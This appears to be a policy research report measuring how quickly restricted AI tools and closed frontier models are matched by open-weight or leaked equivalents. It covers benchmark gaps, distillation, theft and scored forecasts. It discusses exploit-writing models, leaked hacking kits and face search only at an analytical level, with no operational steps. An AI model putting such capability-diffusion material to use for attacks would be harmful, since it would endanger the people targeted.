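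Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from METR, a research group that measures how long a task AI models can complete, based on the time it takes a person. In September the best closed models could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open-weight models could, a difference of 0.8 of a doubling. Closed models had been doubling their task length every 5.5 months, so they had passed the open-weight models' September level about 4.4 months earlier, which is the backward-looking gap. Open-weight models had been doubling theirs every 3.9 months. If that pace held, they would reach the closed models' September level in 3.1 months, which is the forward-looking gap.

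| Estimate | What it covers | Gap | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIME, November 2024 | Models up to late 2024 | About 1 year | Standard tests and training computation |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3) | ECI, near-ties count as level |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the strict rule | ECI |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Summer 2026 | 4.4 months | METR task lengths |
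| Raschka, December 2026 | 3 December 2026 | 3.1 months | Artificial Analysis index |

The difference between 3.5 and 4 months is well within the uncertainty of the October figure, and the other rows use different measures, so the table doesn't show whether the gap is growing or shrinking. Researchers who have looked for a trend disagree. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and argue that open-weight models take half as long to catch up in each era as in the one before. By their count, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5, the model that began the latest era, after 4.8 months, compared with 8.5 months in the previous era. But on their own tests GPT-5.2 was stronger than Opus 4.5, and open-weight models took six months to pass GPT-5.2, which is well over half of 8.5.

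Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, found that the gap shrank steadily on Artificial Analysis's main index from summer 2024 to June 2026. When Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, repeated the measurement on 18 benchmarks, the average gap was almost flat, at just under five months. The choice of index can also change the order of the leading models. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's main index (Franzen 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*), while GPT-6 Astra shared first place on ECI with a score of 169 (Mantell and Stewart).

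### Models that run on one graphics card

Few people can run the most capable open-weight models on their own hardware. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, which would take up 1,500 gigabytes even if compressed to half a byte each. The largest gaming cards have a few dozen gigabytes of memory. Most people therefore use such a model through a hosting company, as they did with Llama 3.1 405B.

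For someone who wants to run a model privately at home, the relevant comparison is between the frontier and the best model that fits on one consumer graphics card. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that such models matched the frontier within a year. Home users therefore wait longer than a company with a rack of chips, possibly by half a year or more. The finding predates the jump in closed models' abilities in April 2026, so home users may now be further behind.

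### Public and private tests

The threshold method, which doesn't use an index, sets a series of scores on each benchmark, usually 5 percentage points apart. It then measures the time between a closed model first reaching each score and an open-weight model matching it. For instance, OpenAI's o1-preview was the first closed model to reach several of these scores, in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was the first open-weight model to match them, 4.3 months later.

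The chart plots each gap at the open-weight model's release date. Plotting gaps at the closed model's release date would make recent ones look too short, because open-weight models have not yet matched many recent closed models and only the shorter gaps are known.

A single open-weight release can close several gaps of different lengths. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released in April 2026, might close a five-month gap with Gemini 3 Pro and an eight-month gap with an older model on the same benchmark. The method counts each pair of models only once per benchmark. It also discards a score threshold if an important model was never tested and would probably have crossed it first, which is a matter of judgement. Claude Opus 4.7 made most of those judgements in the spring 2026 analysis, and the people running the analysis overruled some, always to keep more data.

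The analysis found about 110 gaps across 17 benchmarks. Open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can read, and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private ones. Public benchmarks therefore understate the gap by almost a factor of two. On both kinds of benchmark, the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and had grown since.

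The factor of two is less certain than the direction of the difference. All three benchmarks in the "reasoning" category were private, so the longer private gap may partly reflect open-weight models being weaker at reasoning puzzles, as well as at unfamiliar questions. Some private tests are also only partly private. OpenAI had access to material from FrontierMath, a collection of hard mathematics problems, and companies have sent questions from another test, ARC-AGI, through closed models' services. Either could have raised closed models' scores and exaggerated the private gap.

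Newer tests support a figure above four months. In September 2026 Epoch AI published a test of visual reasoning that used 60 photos of partly assembled furniture. The best score had risen from 28 to 80 percent in ten months, and open-weight models trailed by about seven months. If each photo counts equally, a month of progress equals about three photos, so the seven-month estimate is rough. It is close to the six to seven months that Barry found for hacking.

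### What biases the estimates

Training for the benchmarks makes the gap look shorter than it is. Developers can build practice tasks that closely resemble a public test, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that open-weight developers do this more aggressively than closed ones. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3, released in July, was close to the best closed models on popular benchmarks but far behind in independent tests of hacking and mathematics. In Mozilla's comparison, which relies mostly on developers' own tests, it scored 88.3 on a test of command-line work, against 88.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On professional work graded by experts, Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points, which means winning about 63 percent of comparisons.

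*On Kimi K3* reports that the model's preliminary ECI score fell exactly on the earlier trend for Chinese models. Experience in practical use is consistent with this. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 might outscore Fable 5 on their own tests, yet they still preferred Fable 5 for daily work. When Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its staff's work, the open-weight ones struggled even with well-defined jobs, which closed models did best. If the difference between public and private tests comes mostly from this bias, the bias shortens the measured gap by about four months. It also has more evidence behind it than any other bias here.

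Luck usually makes the gap look too long. Scores depend partly on chance, so the first model to cross a threshold is often one that scored slightly above its true ability. Benchmarks typically test more closed models than open-weight ones, which gives closed models more chances at a lucky early crossing. If chance typically moves a score by two ECI points, the highest-scoring of four equally capable models will look about 2.1 points too strong on average, and the highest-scoring of two about 1.1. If scores rise 14 points a year, that one-point difference adds just under a month to the measured gap.

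Poor hosting also makes the gap look too long. Evaluators with private questions often avoid sending them to a Chinese developer's own service and instead use an outside company that promises not to keep the data. Those companies sometimes introduce small faults that lower the model's scores and are hard to detect. Nobody has measured the average effect, but individual errors can be very large, as Japan's AI Safety Institute found when it first ran GLM-5.3. Evaluators can make the same kind of error when they run a model themselves. Cloutier and colleagues reduced the risk by running each open-weight model with the software and settings in use when it came out.

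Missing scores can make the gap look larger or smaller than it is. In October 2025 Epoch AI warned that the current gap probably looked too large because some new open-weight models had not yet been tested enough to get an ECI score. Closed developers don't release some of their strongest models, and leaving those out makes the gap look too small.

Raschka's closed line leaves out models that the public cannot use, which matters a great deal for a restricted tool. It dates the level of Claude Fable 5 to 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released it, but Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview to its vetted partners 63 days earlier. If Mythos Preview was about as capable overall as Fable 5, the gap between it and Amazon's Ergo was 238 days, not 175. The gap would be longer still if counted from the end of Mythos's training, which Cloutier and colleagues suggest may have been in mid-February, 114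 days before Fable 5's release. Open-weight developers also hold models back before publishing them, so the published gap understates the distance between the laboratories only by the difference between the two delays.

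## Why some tools spread faster than others

The lag between a restricted tool and its public copy has ranged from zero to fifteen years. The table lists the cases from shortest lag to longest, followed by censored cases, where only a minimum lag is known. Each lag starts when the developer announced the tool, or at its first known use, and ends when outsiders could download something comparable. Downloads mark the end because no company can take them back. Face search and photo location reached the public as websites and apps, so their lags end when those became available.

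In the last column, "rival" means another company, "rebuild" means a version made by students, academics or hobbyists, and "leak" includes theft and resale.

| Restricted original | Public copy | Lag | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearview AI, identifying a stranger (by November 2019) | PimEyes, about 2017 | None | Rival |
| Voice Engine (March 2024) | XTTS, September 2023 | None | Rival |
| LLaMA (February 2023) | The same weights, March 2023 | About a week | Leak |
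| PIGEON (July 2023) | GeoSpy's website, August 2023 | Weeks | Rebuild |
| GeoSpy for police, naming the city (by January 2025) | ChatGPT with o3, April 2025 | Under 3 months | Rival |
| o1-preview (September 2024) | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4.3 months | Rival |
| DALL-E 2 (April 2022) | Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | 4.5 months | Rival |
| DarkSword (by November 2025) | GitHub copy, March 2026 | At least 4.5 months | Leak |
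| Mythos Preview, writing exploits (April 2026) | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | 4.7 months | Rival |
| AlphaFold 3 (May 2024) | Boltz-1, November 2024 | 6 months | Rebuild |
| GPT-2 (February 2019) | OpenGPT-2, August 2019 | 6 months | Rebuild |
| VALL-E (January 2023) | XTTS, September 2023 | 8 months | Rival |
| Sora (February 2024) | HunyuanVideo, December 2024 | 9.5 months | Rival |
| Imagen (May 2022) | DeepFloyd IF, April 2023 | 11 months | Rival |
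| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 16 months | Rival |
| Face2Face (March 2016) | Reddit face-swap code, December 2017 | 21 months | Rebuild |
| GPT-3 (May 2020) | BLOOM, July 2022 | 25 months | Rebuild |
| Coruna (by June 2023) | Criminals' version, December 2025 | At least 2.5 years | Leak |
| VoCo (November 2016) | Liège student's code, June 2019 | 2 years 7 months | Rebuild |
| Google's face search (May 2011) | FindFace, February 2016 | 4 years 8 months | Rival |
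| EternalBlue (about 2012) | Shadow Brokers' copy, April 2017 | At least 5 years | Leak |
| Pegasus, on out-of-date iPhones (August 2016) | DarkSword's GitHub copy, March 2026 | 9 years 7 months | Leak |
| Cell-site simulators (1995) | Home-made version, 2010 | 15 years | Rebuild |
| OpenAI models that beat AISI's hardest network (December 2026) | None without safeguards | A few days so far | Censored |
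| Mythos 5 (by June 2026) | None in tests up to October | Over 4 months | Censored |
| GeoSpy for police, naming the building (by January 2025) | None known | Over 22 months | Censored |
| Clearview AI's full index (by November 2019) | None known | Over 7 years | Censored |
| Pegasus, on updated iPhones (August 2016) | None known | Over 10 years | Censored |

Hacking Team's Flash exploit is missing because its starting date is unknown.

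Rivals ended 11 of the 23 finished lags, rebuilds ended seven, and leaks ended five. The developer's own full release never came first. OpenAI eventually published all of GPT-2, but only after the Brown students had released a model of the same size. GPT-3 is an exception if a monitored service counts as a public copy, because OpenAI opened the service to everyone after 18 months. The list may exaggerate the pattern, because a tool its developer quietly released before anyone copied it would not have become a well-known case.

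With about two dozen hand-picked cases, we cannot separate causes that occurred together. Between 2019 and 2026, computing became cheaper, more companies learned to train large models, developers began selling access to models that others could distil, and Chinese companies started publishing their best weights. Any of these could explain why recent lags for language models are shorter. The cases can still show that a proposed cause is unnecessary, if a tool spread quickly without it, or insufficient, if a tool spread slowly despite it.

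### Falling costs

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how AI capabilities spread as computing gets cheaper. Better hardware performs more operations per dollar, and better training methods get the same performance from fewer operations. The cost of training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, or about 3.8-fold a year.

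"Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities" distinguishes two effects. The access effect is that more people can reach a given level of performance as it gets cheaper. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance, so the biggest spenders improve too. If everyone benefits equally, the biggest spenders discover each new ability first and have something better by the time smaller groups reach it.

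The access effect implies a waiting time. If the cost of a given level of performance falls by a factor r each year, somebody with a budget of b can afford a model that originally cost B after

ln(B / b) / ln(r) years.

If a model costs $10 million to build and that cost falls fourfold each year, a company with $1 million can afford to build it after about 20 months, and a group of students with $50,000 after nearly four years. A rival that already has $10 million can start at once, so its lag depends on whether it knows how to build the model and wants to.

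GPT-2 and GPT-3 fit this account, since students could afford to copy the first but not the second. EternalBlue does not fit, because a typical exploit in RAND's data took only about 22 days to build. It stayed out of public hands for five years because the flaw was hard to find and the NSA kept it secret, not because it was expensive to build. Mythos Preview also fits badly. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as Z.ai and MiniMax combined, yet it took Z.ai less than five months to come close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits.

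The leaders' advantage shrinks as a tool nears what Pilz and colleagues call a performance ceiling, the point where further improvement stops being useful. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better one would be almost no more useful. Voice cloning may be close to such a ceiling for fraud, because a cloned voice that already fools a relative on the telephone hardly needs to improve. Hacking has no obvious ceiling as long as defenders keep repairing their systems.

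The cost of running a trained model has fallen even faster. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell about 13-fold a year. It fell fastest just after a model first reached the score, at a rate of 75-fold a year, and slowed to 4.7-fold two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) had earlier estimated a five- to tenfold fall each year.

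If the cost of hacking with AI fell at the average rate of 13-fold a year, the $1,000 of computing that GLM-5.3 used to build its Firefox attack would cost under $80 after one year. Nobody has shown that it falls that fast, and none of the five tests involves computer security.

The economist Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, takes these figures to mean that open models threaten the leading companies less than they seem to, because the leaders' models are getting cheaper as well as better. This performance effect matters to a company choosing a supplier, but a criminal who needs one particular ability gains from the access effect however far ahead the leaders are. The criminal's targets can still benefit from the leaders' advantage if they use the better models for defence.

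### Published methods and data

AlphaFold 3, a Google DeepMind program, predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and the molecules that bind to them. Drug developers use these predictions, but Pilz and colleagues warn that similar biological design tools could help someone develop a weapon. When DeepMind announced AlphaFold 3 in May 2024, it published the method but withheld the code and weights.

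Scientists could use AlphaFold 3 only through a website that limited the number and types of predictions and did not let them test how proteins would behave with potential drugs. DeepMind said this balanced research access against commercial interests, since its sister company Isomorphic Labs was using the program to discover drugs. After scientists complained that they could not check the results, DeepMind promised to release the code within six months. It released the code on time but gave the weights only to academics who asked, according to a *Nature* article excerpted in Human Progress's *AI Protein Prediction Tool AlphaFold3 Is Now More Open*.

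Others were already building substitutes. BiopharmaTrend's *AlphaFold3 Goes Open Source* lists Chai-1, which ran on a website with similar restrictions, and an unrestricted program from Ligo Biosciences that could do only some of what AlphaFold 3 does. In November 2024 a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) described Boltz-1. *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling* (Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues, 2025) reports accuracy on a par with AlphaFold 3. The team published the weights, code and training data for anyone to use, including companies.

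The Boltz-1 project took four months, according to MIT News' *MIT researchers introduce Boltz-1, a fully open-source model for predicting biomolecular structures*. The team started from DeepMind's published approach and trained on the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of structures that biologists have built over 70 years. Cleaning that data was one of the hardest parts. Similarly, a small group of academics had come close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, according to Epoch AI.

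The lag is longer under a stricter test of parity. *Analysing open-source protein folding models for nanobody binding prediction* reports that Boltz-2, the successor to Boltz-1, was still slightly less accurate than AlphaFold 3. On one test of how antibodies attach to their targets, AlphaFold 3 succeeded 47.9 percent of the time, well ahead of the other models (*AI-driven drug reposition for pathogens*). The Chinese company ByteDance released Protenix-v1 in February 2026 and described it as the first open program to beat AlphaFold 3 with the same size and computing budget and training data from the same period (*Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery*, 2026). By that standard, the lag was 21 months instead of six.

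Publishing the method is not enough to make a tool spread quickly. OpenAI published GPT-3's method, and the lag was still 25 months. GPT-3 and AlphaFold 3 differ in cost as well as in data. Training an earlier version of AlphaFold took about a thousandth of the computation used to train GPT-3, so a university could afford to copy a program of this kind. AlphaFold 3's short lag therefore cannot be credited to openness alone.

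### Distillation

Distillation lets a developer learn from a stronger model without knowing how its maker built it. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them, and assembling 10,750 training examples in two languages for one of Alibaba's Qwen models. They warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs. Reuters journalists found the paper among more than 300 Chinese documents they reviewed for AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

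On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling US AI models on an industrial scale since at least late 2024. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. The agencies alleged that Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026. They also argued that DeepSeek's well-known training cost figure of $5.6 million leaves out what it spent on distilled data (The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the accusations as an attack on China's AI development.

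Distillation is not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' outputs to build competing ones. When American officials raised the subject in Chengdu in July, Chinese regulators defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no specific promises. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. AsiaOne reports that two people who know how Chinese developers work called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

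From patchy evidence, Epoch AI guesses that distillation cuts the computing needed for broad ability several-fold, which would narrow a tenfold disadvantage in computing but not remove it. Narrow skills can take much less computing to copy. Distillation also transfers less ability to smaller models. DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5 percent on a set of postgraduate science questions. Two Qwen models trained on R1's outputs scored 62.1 percent (32 billion parameters) and 33.8 percent (1.5 billion).

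In Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026), Lambert argues that distillation, or training on another model's answers, was not the main reason for GLM-5.3's success. Z.ai built the model on the same base as GLM-5.2 and attributed the improvement to much more practice on a wider range of tasks. This kind of training requires simulated environments and computers to run them, and distillation provides neither. Lambert puts more weight on release dates. Z.ai probably publishes within days of finishing a model, while OpenAI and Anthropic spend months testing theirs, and Z.ai can use those months for more training.

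An April test supports the idea that a distilled model can have strengths that it didn't get from the original. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) compared Z.ai's GLM-5.1 with Claude Opus 4.6, from which Z.ai had allegedly distilled it. GLM-5.1 did better on ten private hacking scenarios based on real flaws that Lebovic's team had found. A White House memo had just claimed that models distilled this way do not match the original's full performance. Ten scenarios are too few to rank the models in general, but because the flaws were unpublished, developers could not have trained on them.

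Of the finished cases, DeepSeek-R1 best fits the distillation explanation, although DeepSeek denies that R1 copied OpenAI's reasoning examples. It is less clear whether distillation explains GLM-5.3. Anthropic never sold Mythos Preview to the public, so Z.ai had no ordinary way to collect its answers, but it could have collected them from GPT-5.5, which was on sale with safeguards and was about as good at hacking overall. Restricting one model therefore blocks distillation only while no comparable model is on sale. Boltz-1 needed no distillation because its developers could train it on 70 years of laboratory results.

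### Secrecy and theft

Leading developers now publish much less about their methods. Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI described GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019 but revealed almost nothing of the kind about GPT-4 in 2023. GPT-4's 16-month lag is consistent with secrecy slowing the spread of these tools. The o1-preview case doesn't fit that explanation, because OpenAI hid the model's reasoning steps and DeepSeek still released a model that matched it on several benchmarks 4.3 months later.

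Secrecy seems to work better when outsiders don't know that a capability exists. The NSA never announced EternalBlue, so no competitor set out to match it the way others did with GPT-3. Epoch AI compares a published breakthrough to the first sub-four-minute mile, which showed other runners that it was possible.

Theft spreads exploits more easily than large AI models. An exploit kit is a small set of files that any competent holder can use, and four of the five leaks in the table put exploits into circulation. The other is LLaMA, whose smaller versions fitted on one graphics card. No known theft has put a frontier model's weights into public hands, though AI trade secrets are also a target. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer on charges of stealing such secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale"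 campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A government that stole a model's weights would have good reason to keep them to itself, so the public's lag would continue.

### Why companies give weights away

Several companies built models like GPT-3 and kept the weights to themselves. Many Chinese developers publish theirs, for a mixture of reasons:

- Wide use improves the models. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, argues that free weights and low prices attract users, whose work leads to better models and then more users. By March 2026 developers had made over 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models.
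- Chinese companies have enough chips to train models but not to serve the whole world, and foreign laws limit what data customers can send to Chinese servers. Customers who download the weights can run them wherever they like, as *American AI is locked down and proprietary* points out.
- The large vendors earn their money from cloud computing. Open weights bring in developers who then rent machines, according to The Bamboo Works' *Where China’s AI models really make money*.
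- Investors watch the rankings. Lambert thinks that public benchmark scores directly affect Z.ai's share price.

Demand for open-weight models is also growing. The head of one software company told Axios that their use had surged because the leading closed models were too expensive, and Mozilla's technology chief said that cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less for routine work (Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026)). Competition can also lead a company to release its weights. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes how Baidu, which had kept its models closed, began publishing some of its best weights and cited DeepSeek's example.

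Companies can also stop releasing their models openly, as Alibaba did with its newer video generators. Meta, whose Llama 3.1 ended the lag between GPT-4 and open models, reportedly decided to keep its next main model closed, then said it would eventually offer open versions, according to Epoch AI. If the few companies near the frontier stopped releasing open models, lags could grow without any change in technology.

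Commercial motives explain most of the cases where a rival released a comparable tool, but not the cases where someone rebuilt the original. The Brown students published OpenGPT-2 to show how easily others could replicate GPT-2, and the Reddit user who started the face-swap craze was a hobbyist. When individuals can afford to make a copy, they don't need a business reason to release it.

### What keeps the oldest cases censored

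Among the cases in this report that have not yet reached the public, Clearview's index and Pegasus's ability to break into updated phones have been restricted the longest. Legal rules against scraping and the ACLU settlement explain much of the delay for Clearview's index.

Legal restrictions did much less to slow the spread in other cases. AlphaFold 3's licence forbade commercial use, which gave companies a reason to want a substitute and researchers a reason to build one. The June order on foreign access to Anthropic's models did not apply to GLM-5.2. Lawfare doubted that the White House's April promise of action against distillation would frighten Chinese developers. Lambert, in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), thinks a ban on open models above a certain size would be impossible to implement. Training a model somewhat behind the frontier costs little compared with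 running one for many customers, so he expects that another country would train and publish such a model, and Americans would use it with less oversight.

The effect of liability is largely untested, since none of these lags depended on a court making a developer pay for what other people did with its published weights. Such a rule would probably deter Meta or Black Forest Labs more than an anonymous uploader, who has few assets a court could seize.

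Pegasus remains ahead of leaked kits like DarkSword because NSO's customers pay for the constant upkeep it needs, while leaked kits lack that upkeep. Clearview's index also needs upkeep, because a face search becomes less useful over time if it stops collecting photos.

A tool can still do harm without upkeep, as Coruna did on phones whose owners had not updated them. Models that write exploits may also make upkeep cheaper. GLM-5.3's files don't change, but it can turn newly published security fixes into new attacks, so its users may be able to replace exploits that stop working without paying a company like NSO. It has not been shown to do this for an updated iPhone.

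### Whether the gap will widen again

Lambert expects American closed developers to pull clearly ahead of open-weight ones, mainly because they have more data from users. Developers now improve models largely by having them practise tasks, and some of the most useful tasks come from people at work. OpenAI and Anthropic run popular programs that use models to do office work and write software, and they may be able to train directly on users' feedback. A developer whose customers run its model on their own machines sees much less of what they do. In Interconnects, Lambert also expects Chinese developers to start having trouble raising money as early as late 2026, and their models to show the effects three to nine months later.

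Larger budgets could have the same effect. American companies are building data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each, while US export controls limit how many advanced chips Chinese companies can buy. The US government announced further restrictions in November 2026. Companies with the most chips can also run more copies of their best models to speed up their research. Before GLM-5.3 came out, Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, suggested that the gap might in fact be "widening" (quoted by Epoch AI).

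The main reply is that the leaders already had far more computing power in 2025, yet the gap did not grow much, which Lambert finds surprising. Epoch AI attributes this to a roughly constant ratio between the two sides' computing power, so a larger ratio could still produce a larger gap. Chinese developers may also get around the limits by smuggling chips or renting them abroad.

User data may not favour the closed companies either. Z.ai releases its models sooner, so people use them sooner, and according to Interconnects this could help Chinese developers if training comes to depend on user feedback. American data companies also sell training environments to Chinese developers, possibly including many of the same ones that the leading American companies use.

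For a single restricted tool, the lag is roughly the developer's lead when the tool appears, divided by the speed at which others improve. On Epoch AI's general index, an 8-point lead and progress of 14 points a year give a lag of about seven months. If larger budgets raised the lead to 14 points, the lag would be a year. If a shortage of money also halved the followers' speed, it would be two years.

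The jump in April 2026 was a partial test. By mid-October, an open-weight model had come close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits, but no open-weight model had matched it on Epoch AI's whole cyber index.

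## Past forecasts and how they turned out

Forecasters have mostly expected public copies of restricted tools to appear later than they did, and the resulting harm to come sooner or be worse than anyone has yet recorded. Both findings rest on about ten forecasts, several of which are too vague to score.

A forecast is easy to judge if it names an ability, a test of whether a public copy matches the restricted tool, and a date. The forecast was too slow if the public copy arrived before that date and too fast if it arrived later. The size of the error is the time between the forecast date and the copy's arrival.

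### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

When OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 in February 2019, it did not say when others would match it. It expected its strategy to limit how many organisations initially published a copy, and promised to discuss the strategy again in six months.

Professional developers behaved much as OpenAI had hoped. In August OpenAI reported that Hugging Face and the Allen Institute had adopted similar staged releases, and that Nvidia had trained a model of the same type with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as the full GPT-2. Days later, about six months after OpenAI's announcement, the two Brown students released the first full-size copy. The forecast was right in direction, but its error can't be measured because OpenAI never said how much time it hoped to gain. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI acknowledged that it had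 been unsure whether others would follow, and how quickly.

Cottier (2022), in *Implications of large language model diffusion for AI governance*, predicted that rising costs would make future models harder to replicate. He gave no date, but his study for Rethink Priorities measured a gap of 23 months between GPT-3 and Meta's equivalent. If "harder" meant "slower", the public should have waited until at least February 2025 for an equal of GPT-4. Llama 3.1 405B arrived in July 2024, at least seven months earlier than the forecast implied.

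He was right that costs would rise, but the public needs only one company that can afford to build an equal model and is willing to give it away, and by 2024 Meta was one. In *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, another part of the study, Cottier also expected future leading models to spread by different routes from GPT-3's. They did, starting with the LLaMA leak a few months later, though such a general forecast was easy to meet.

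The forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold hosted questions about when an open model would match GPT-4. If Llama 3.1 405B was the first to do so, a question with a deadline at the end of 2023 would resolve no, and one with a deadline at the end of 2024 would resolve yes. A narrower test, such as short programming problems, could give an earlier date.

Forecasts on such sites are probabilities, usually scored by the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave 80 percent to an open equivalent appearing by the end of 2024 scores 0.04, and someone who gave 30 percent scores 0.49. Because the probabilities change with the news, the score also depends on which day's probability is used.

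In November 2024, Epoch AI expected open models to trail closed models by about a year and thought the gap might shrink. DeepSeek published R1 two months later. Epoch AI's later estimate of the average gap was 3.5 months, but part of the drop came from a change of method. CAISI, using a different method, judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a gap of six months. On private benchmarks the gap was 8 to 10 months. The one-year figure was therefore too long by between two and eight and a half months. Epoch AI was right that the gap might shrink, but only a wider gap would have been strong evidence against that forecast.

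### How soon others would match Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it warned that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate" (quoted by Lambert), and that they might reach people with no commitment to using them safely. GLM-5.3's weights came out 143 days later. Anthropic was right, but this shows little forecasting skill, because a lag of two weeks or eighteen months would also have fitted its wording.

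Anthropic could have forecast that by 7 October a model anyone could download would score at least 50 percent on ExploitBench in a government test. CAISI's test of GLM-5.3 would have proved that forecast correct in September.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Six reasons Claude Mythos is an inflection point for AI* cited a report that OpenAI was about six months behind Anthropic in building a comparable model. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appeared within weeks, and it was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Because OpenAI put it on general sale, some people called it "Mythos-like hacking, open to all", according to O'Reilly's *Radar trends to watch May 2026* (2026).

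GPT-5.5 was weaker than Mythos Preview at writing exploits, so a stricter test of the forecast would require a later model. By 14 August, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was ahead of GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, according to Z.ai's figures in Axios. That puts OpenAI near Mythos Preview's level after about four months at most. The six-month estimate was therefore too long by about five months if GPT-5.5 counts, and by at least two months under the stricter test.

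*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, cited an estimate that Chinese models were seven months behind American ones. It also cited a British government assessment that AI's hacking abilities were doubling every four months, having previously doubled every eight. IAPS expected these abilities to spread beyond Anthropic and the United States. Seven months from Mythos Preview's announcement is 7 November, and GLM-5.3's weights came out 71 days before that. But no open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's broader cyber index by 16 October, so by that measure seven months may prove about right.

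Forecasts based on measured gaps were more accurate. In July, AISI reported a gap of four to seven months. For Mythos Preview, that gives a window from 7 August to 7 November, and GLM-5.3 falls within it. AISI's earlier range of six to ten months would have given October at the earliest.

Lambert made the most clearly wrong forecast. "I don't expect an open-weights Mythos this year", he wrote in spring 2026, in a list of forecasts on Interconnects AI. He expected Chinese laboratories to specialise in cheap models for automating business tasks instead of competing directly with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, also on Interconnects AI, he thought open-weight models could not yet work as reliably as closed ones across varied situations but had often kept pace on important benchmarks. Hacking, he thought, might turn out to be a skill on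 which they could also keep pace.

Lambert's forecast failed if he meant the ability to find and exploit software flaws. He had expected a Chinese laboratory to specialise, and Z.ai did, but it chose this skill. He later judged that its GLM-5.3 had crossed the Mythos threshold four months before the year ended. If he meant general ability, the forecast probably still failed. When Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November, the model matched Claude Fable 5.1, a newer Anthropic model than Mythos Preview, on Artificial Analysis's index.

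A forecaster could reasonably have expected a longer wait. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of trend, and adding that to a typical four-month gap would have put an open-weight equal in March 2027. But this calculation assumes a fixed trend, and GLM-5.3's developers could concentrate their training on the skill that Anthropic had just shown to be possible.

### The forecast for 3 December 2026

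In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (2026) drew a straight line through the shrinking gap between open-weight and closed models on Artificial Analysis's main index. The line reached zero around 3 December, about six months after he wrote. The forecast would therefore be correct if the best open-weight model scored as high as the best closed model on that one index on that day.

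On the predicted date, the gap was still 93 days, and even Amazon's Ergo, released two days earlier, was 175 days behind. The gap has still not reached zero, so the full error in the predicted date is not yet known.

Dborin did not believe the headline and compared the line with his flat 18-benchmark average of just under five months. Most of the change had come from coding, where the gap had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while on most of the other benchmarks it had grown moderately. The actual gap of 3.1 months is closer to his flat average than to zero, although the two figures measure different things.

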